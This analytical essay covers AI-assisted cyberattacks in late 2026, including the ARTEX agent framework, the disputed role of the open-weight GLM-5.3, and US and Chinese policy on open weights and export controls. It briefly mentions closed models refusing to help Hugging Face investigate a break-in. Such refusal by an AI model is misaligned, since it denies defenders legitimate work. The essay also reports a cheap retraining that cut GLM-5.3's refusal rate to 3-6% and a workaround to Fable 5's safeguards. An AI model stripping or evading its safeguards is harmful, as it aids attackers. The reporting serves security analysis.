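The NCSC thought that these frameworks made attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper, but didn't let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The increase in speed could still be considerable. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), Microsoft found that a Chinese state-aligned group using ARTEX sometimes gained privileged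 access to an organisation's cloud systems within three hours of first targeting it.

The clearest numbers come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the earlier daily rate. AI may have played a part in many of these breaches, but the count also includes breaches that didn't involve it. One break-in at a shared supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less than the number of reports.

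The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in early December that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks. The Hacker News noted that CISA gave no total and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the bureau did not identify the agencies targeted or the people responsible, and announced no arrests.

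The NCSC's warning of a marked rise seems to conflict with what British officials were telling reporters three weeks earlier. On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that software makers were finding. Both could be true if attackers were mostly using stolen passwords and badly configured systems, which don't require newly discovered flaws. The NCSC's description of the attacks fits this explanation. If so, the autumn rise would mostly not be the danger Amodei described, which depended on newly found flaws.

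### Attacks traced to particular models

Investigators have publicly linked GLM-5.3 to one series of attacks. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, reports that seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. Two of them reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that CrowdStrike linked attacks on Korean firms to a server running ARTEX. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 for additional sessions.

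CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. The attacker's identity, the full extent of the breaches and the amount of data stolen remained unconfirmed, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

GLM-5.3 had only a supporting role, and these attacks did not depend on its main strength. According to Vehent, the attackers got in through missing permission checks like the one in Semgrep's invoice example. GLM-5.3 had shown no improvement over GLM-5.2 at spotting such flaws, so an older model would probably have been enough.

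DeepSeek also appears in reports of the larger campaigns. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that a China-linked group used ARTEX with DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM". The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malware at nine of them, according to The Hacker News.

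Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) cautions that CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from a government or a victim. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks. But it recovered transcripts of the AI agents' work from the attackers' server, and these are good evidence of how the group used AI.

Attackers had also used open-weight models well before GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 existed. In June 2025, Google's threat researchers identified malware from the Russian group APT28 that used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands during operations against Ukraine. Vehent argues that the model only had to be good enough for the job, even if it was far from the frontier.

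### Lambert, Saxe and the missing evidence

On 6 October, Lambert argued that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although its weights had been available for more than a month. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The next day, CrowdStrike published its findings on the Korean breaches. The breaches had already been in the news, but few people outside the investigation could have known that the attacker had used GLM-5.3.

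Lambert was still right that nobody had shown GLM-5.3 causing great harm, but a month without reports is weak evidence that it caused none. Attackers need time to set up a new model, victims to notice a breach, and investigators to work out what happened and decide whether to publish. The FBI first issued an alert about ARTEX in mid-November, although attackers had been misusing it since at least August.

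Suppose that attackers had used GLM-5.3 in ten serious attacks by 6 October, 39 days after the release. If each attack had a 5% chance of detection, attribution to the model and publication by then, the chance of no public report would be

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

So silence would be likely even if the attacks had happened. If each attack's chance of coming to light rose to 50% after a year, the chance of continued silence would fall to about 0.1%, and Lambert's argument would be much stronger. These numbers are illustrative, but the argument depends on how often investigators can identify the model used in an attack.

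Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. A bank's logs show the requests that reached its servers, but not which model wrote them. The ARTEX framework sometimes leaves its name in those requests, so the FBI could list signs of its use, but these don't identify the model because ARTEX works with any model. In both of CrowdStrike's cases, the attackers had left their own files exposed on the internet, and the Korean attacker had also typed personal details into an AI session. More careful attackers would be less likely to appear in such reports, and they may prefer different models.

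Attribution is even harder when an attacker uses several models. The Korean attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok through Claude Code, a tool normally used with Claude. News reports also describe the attacker asking "Claude" where to sell stolen data, but a record of a Claude Code session doesn't by itself prove which model answered. Even when investigators know which models an attacker used, they may not know whether the attack would have failed without one of them.

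In late June, soon after the release of GLM-5.2, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued that this difficulty was the danger. His essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes closed models as a panopticon for attackers. An attacker might open a fake account and talk the model into helping, but the developer would keep a record that could later reveal the attacker's methods and targets. By contrast, anyone could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips and, Saxe thought, easily retrain it to accept any request.

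Saxe cared more about whether GLM-5.2 could carry out long tasks unsupervised than about how it compared with Mythos at building exploits. He thought this ability could help criminals with break-ins, malware and fraud. He expected a black market in private access to such models, and he wanted defenders to get the best closed models as widely as possible, even if some attackers got them too. In his view, restricting Mythos mainly hurt defenders, who had been fixing the flaws it found much faster than attackers were exploiting new ones.

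The autumn attacks support much of this. Criminals and state-backed groups used AI agents for long sequences of ordinary attack steps, as Saxe had predicted, and the NCSC's illegal resellers resemble his black market. But the public reports mostly name DeepSeek, so he seems to have been wrong about which model attackers would favour. (One of his readers had been surprised that DeepSeek's models weren't already more popular with them.)

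It's also unclear how many attackers stopped using models that a provider could monitor. Vehent notes that Google has seen a China-linked group run open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no provider could suspend its account. But CrowdStrike's report on the 200 organisations calls DeepSeek a "commercial" model. That may mean the group it describes used a paid service, and a provider might still have been able to log its requests and cut it off.

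Saxe's argument also affects how to read the public evidence. Developers of closed models can find misuse in their own logs and publish it, as Anthropic did when it shut down a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that had run largely without human help. Nobody has comparable logs for an open-weight model run on a private server. Published cases will therefore tend to understate attacks with open-weight models relative to those with closed ones.

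Vehent and the NCSC disagree about how easy the attacks are to spot. The NCSC calls the frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect, while Vehent stresses that each request to the Korean banks looked normal and that the requests came from dozens of addresses. How easy the attacks are to spot probably depends on how the defender checks requests. A bank that compares them across its systems can see that someone is going through its records in order, but one that checks each request separately may see nothing wrong. The NCSC also warned that future frameworks might be quieter.

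### Why the timing doesn't show a cause

The NCSC dates the rise in attacks from September, just after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Amodei's argument predicts this timing, but other things changed at about the same time. ARTEX, released in July, gave attackers a ready-made harness, and tests have shown that the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. Attackers were misusing ARTEX by August, possibly before they could download GLM-5.3. Illegal resellers were also offering access to other models.

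ARTEX kept spreading after it disappeared from GitHub, the code-sharing site, on 8 October. The Hacker News reported a count of 8,427 control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after 8 October. Some belong to researchers and professional testers. Still, the growth makes the framework at least as good an explanation for the rise as any one model.

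Better detection could also account for part of it. Once CrowdStrike, Microsoft and the FBI had described what ARTEX attacks looked like, other investigators could recognise them, including in older logs. An attack they would have attributed to an ordinary criminal in July might have counted as AI-assisted in November.

The attackers' methods are a better clue to GLM-5.3's role than the timing. If its skill at building exploits were driving the rise, investigators should have found more attacks on previously unknown or newly patched flaws. Instead, CISA described the same tactics aimed at the same vulnerabilities, only faster and against more organisations at once. Attackers may be using GLM-5.3 to build exploits that nobody has yet discovered or traced. To show that, investigators would need something like the transcripts CrowdStrike recovered, with GLM-5.3 building a working attack that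 the attacker then used on a victim.

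## How buyers, developers and governments responded

Many American companies now use Chinese open-weight models, mostly because they are cheap and good enough for routine work. This supports the part of Amodei's forecast about competition, but it provides little evidence about hacking, since the best-documented users wanted the models for customer support and programming. Leading developers acted as though strong hacking skills would spread within months. The American and Chinese governments both considered restricting open-weight models, but neither stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

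### Prices and adoption

In July, a million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 from Claude Fable 5, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, as Constantin reported in *Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Token prices can mislead, though, because some models write much more than others to finish the same job. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the cost per task on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability:

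| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | $2.34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 61 | $0.84 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | $0.84 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | $0.68 |

Opus 5 cost about three and a half times as much per task as GLM-5.3. But Grok 4.6, an American closed model, cost the same as Kimi K3 and scored slightly higher. A buyer who wanted a cheap, capable model could therefore have chosen an American one, but couldn't have downloaded it and run it privately.

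On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published an investigation into why American companies were adopting Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the three companies they used as examples. Airbnb used customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handled roughly 80,000 exchanges a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot AI. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing.

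The chairmen also found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Neither figure measures share of the whole market, because downloaded models may never be used and the OpenRouter ranking excludes purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

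Price explains much of this. Airbnb's chief executive had said that the company relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", a remark the House Homeland Security Committee cited in a letter to him in April. He made it by October 2025, about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Airbnb can't have been relying on Qwen because it matched Mythos. Airbnb also doesn't need a model that can build exploits to answer guests' questions. Companies that want open weights also have few good American options. In the ranking the chairmen used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

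Companies often mixed models for programming, which is a harder test of ability. Cursor estimated that building a web browser from scratch would cost a little over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone, but $1,339 with the work split between its own Composer model and Claude Opus 4.8. Cursor sells Composer, so it had a reason to advertise the saving, but it still used an American model for part of the job. Constantin concluded that companies were still using American developers, but only for work that justified the price. One would expect this if Chinese models were close behind but not yet equal.

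American developers responded with lower prices. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Sonnet 5, as Liu reported in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (2026). These decisions are better evidence of competition than download counts because they cost the companies money, though cheaper computing or rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic could also have played a part. None of the three models was its developer's most capable, so the pressure on prices seems to have been greatest for routine work.

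It's less clear how much Chinese developers gained. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any of them, since both companies could run the weights for free. The chairmen wrote that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses and relied on state support, so today's prices may not last. Zhou (2026) reports in *The Price of Intelligence* that Chinese developers had cut some prices by as much as 99% in six months, but that at least one was now betting on charging frontier prices.

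The chairmen feared that companies would come to depend on Chinese models, as rural phone carriers had on Huawei equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. DoorDash's experience suggests that replacing Chinese models would usually be easier. It told the committees that it could replace one deeply embedded model within six months and move most other uses almost immediately. But companies first have to know which models they are using, and the public learned that Composer 2 had a Chinese base model only when an independent developer discovered it.

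The chairmen wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were six months behind in hacking. They relied on Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 and CAISI's assessment, so their investigation adds no new evidence that Chinese models match Mythos Preview.

### Z.ai's staged release and Brockman's warning

Z.ai publicly cited safety when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no other Chinese developer that had publicly justified a delay this way before. The delay suggests that Z.ai took the model's hacking ability seriously. It was also good publicity, and people had suspected the same of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

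Z.ai presented the model as an answer to Anthropic's approach. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers needed advanced defensive tools, and that a few providers of closed models should not control those tools. It announced an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected projects and give their developers access to the model. Wagner likened the programme to a version of Project Glasswing that treated openness as an advantage.

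Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users and had added filters and monitoring. These measures can work while Z.ai runs the model on its own servers, but not once someone has downloaded the weights. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House investigation, it cost about $4,400 to cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

The delay was therefore the main protection against determined attackers, and it was short. Severe flaws that Mythos Preview found had taken about two weeks on average to patch, so the security partners with early access had time to fix perhaps one batch. A longer delay would have given them more time, but the small teams that Z.ai said it wanted to help would have had to wait longer for the model.

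OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told companies to prepare for the release in a post titled *The Defender's Window*. He wrote that open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier at hacking, and that one due at the end of August seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* noted that he linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it. Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* dates the post to 16 August, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* dates it to 17 August.

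To speed up defence, Brockman advised companies to give their security teams AI agents, scan internet-facing systems, work through their backlog of known flaws and have the agents draft repairs for people to check. When he asked GPT-5.6 Sol to examine his personal website, it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and spent roughly an hour fixing them. Many probably weren't exploitable on their own. He recommended OpenAI's products but said competitors' tools would also work.

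In reply, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* pointed out that Kimi K3 had not achieved arbitrary code execution on any ExploitBench task, which suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat. That is reasonable for Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 completed exploits in tests by both Anthropic and the Japanese institute. Attacks using AI rose from September, as Brockman had predicted, but investigators haven't shown that GLM-5.3 caused the increase.

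OpenAI had taken much the same view as Amodei of how quickly these skills would spread, writing in its cybersecurity action plan that they were unlikely to stay with a few leading American developers "for long". It considered it an open question whether democratic societies could together turn a temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage before malicious actors caught up.

### The letter in defence of open weights

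In July, after Kimi K3 came out, reports appeared that some American officials wanted to restrict Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter against restrictions on open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on 24 July. PPC Land counted 77 signatories at first, and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. OpenAI and Google signed over the first weekend, leaving Anthropic the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

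The signatories argued that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training their own models or paying frontier-model prices for every task. They also wanted customers to be able to keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, they accepted that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that outsiders can examine open models for weaknesses, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

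Amodei denied wanting a ban and agreed with the points about access, competition and control. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In the July post that Anthropic published, he gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case.

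The biological example is convincing, but it transfers poorly to software, where a patch can reach millions of machines within days. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, after closed models had refused to help, also supports the letter. But maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws Mythos Preview found, so access to a good model doesn't by itself make software safe. Neither side had good evidence about which effect was larger, and the letter came out before GLM-5.3 made the question more urgent.

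Many signatories would also benefit from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and DoorDash was already using Chinese models. OpenAI and Google had less to gain because both sell closed models, but they gave up little by signing, since the letter opposed only premature restrictions. Brockman's warning three weeks later was consistent with the letter.

### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

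On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

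Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone but left its other models available. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said other public models could find them without any workaround. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised the concerns.

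Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all developers from releasing new frontier models, because all known safeguards have narrow weaknesses.

The order lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models. The company said it would begin restoring access the next day, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The government dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

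### Whether export limits still help once an open model exists

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while the order was in force. People outside the United States could download GLM-5.2 but couldn't use Fable 5. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at the Americans for "cutting each other off". A security researcher worried that the limits would leave defenders less able to anticipate what Chinese models would soon do.

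A more general argument against limiting foreign access to an American model is that it denies attackers only the abilities they can't get elsewhere. Once an open-weight model is equally good, attackers can download it, while foreign hospitals and banks that obey the rules lose access to the American one. American developers also lose sales, and customers who lost access overnight have a new reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off.

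This argument depends on an equivalent open model existing, and in June none did. GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits, and the order covered Mythos 5, which was stronger still and which GLM-5.3 didn't match either. Limits on the newest model can therefore keep some capabilities from attackers after open models have caught up with an older one. Limits might also slow developers who are trying to catch up, by making it harder to train on the American model's outputs, though those who already use fake accounts would try to get round them.

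Export limits of this kind could only delay access to such capabilities, and probably not for long. The lag of four to seven months reported by AISI suggests how soon an open model might make a given limit pointless, so the government would have to keep moving its restrictions to newer models. It would also need to cover all comparable American models. In June, OpenAI made its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, and Axios reported that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. The chip controls Amodei supports are less vulnerable to open models catching up because they are meant to slow the development of those models.

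The June order was also much broader than the argument for limits requires. It shut out allies, Anthropic's own staff and, in practice, Americans. A rule that admitted vetted foreign defenders could have kept the models from most attackers while doing much less harm.

### American and Chinese policy on open weights

The White House's framework for reviewing new models let developers submit closed models voluntarily but explicitly left open-weight models unrestricted after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials were negotiating separately over whether to limit the use of Chinese models. According to Just Security, they floated measures ranging from a ban in government systems to the use of emergency powers against commercial transactions. Another proposal, which Just Security found puzzling, was to use export controls to limit what American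 companies import.

By the autumn, politicians were focusing on promoting American alternatives. In September, Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, the administration was considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, The Jerusalem Post reported. The House chairmen wanted to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing power. They also recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, Smalley reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

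These measures could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers. They would do little to prevent hacking, because criminals don't seek federal contracts and wouldn't disclose which models they use. Chinese government restrictions on model releases could do more to prevent it, at least for future models.

Over about a month in early summer, Chinese officials and leading technology companies discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to Potkin's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, which covered limits on both open and closed models, according to Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to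 advanced AI models* (2026). In May, Chinese legal scholars had proposed a tiered system in which low-risk open models would only need registration but the most capable might stay inside China.

The Chinese government has good reasons for and against such limits. Mark Witzke, a researcher on technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China might decide, as the United States had, that some models were too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. The consultancy Trivium China (2026) noted that Americans without access to the best American models could use a free Chinese equivalent to attack China. If they attacked other countries instead, China could still get some of the blame. But Chinese models are popular abroad because they are cheap and good enough, and China would lose that advantage if it cut off all new releases.

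Z.ai still published GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, about seven weeks after the talks became public. As late as 20 November, the House chairmen described the restrictions only as something China had "reportedly considered".
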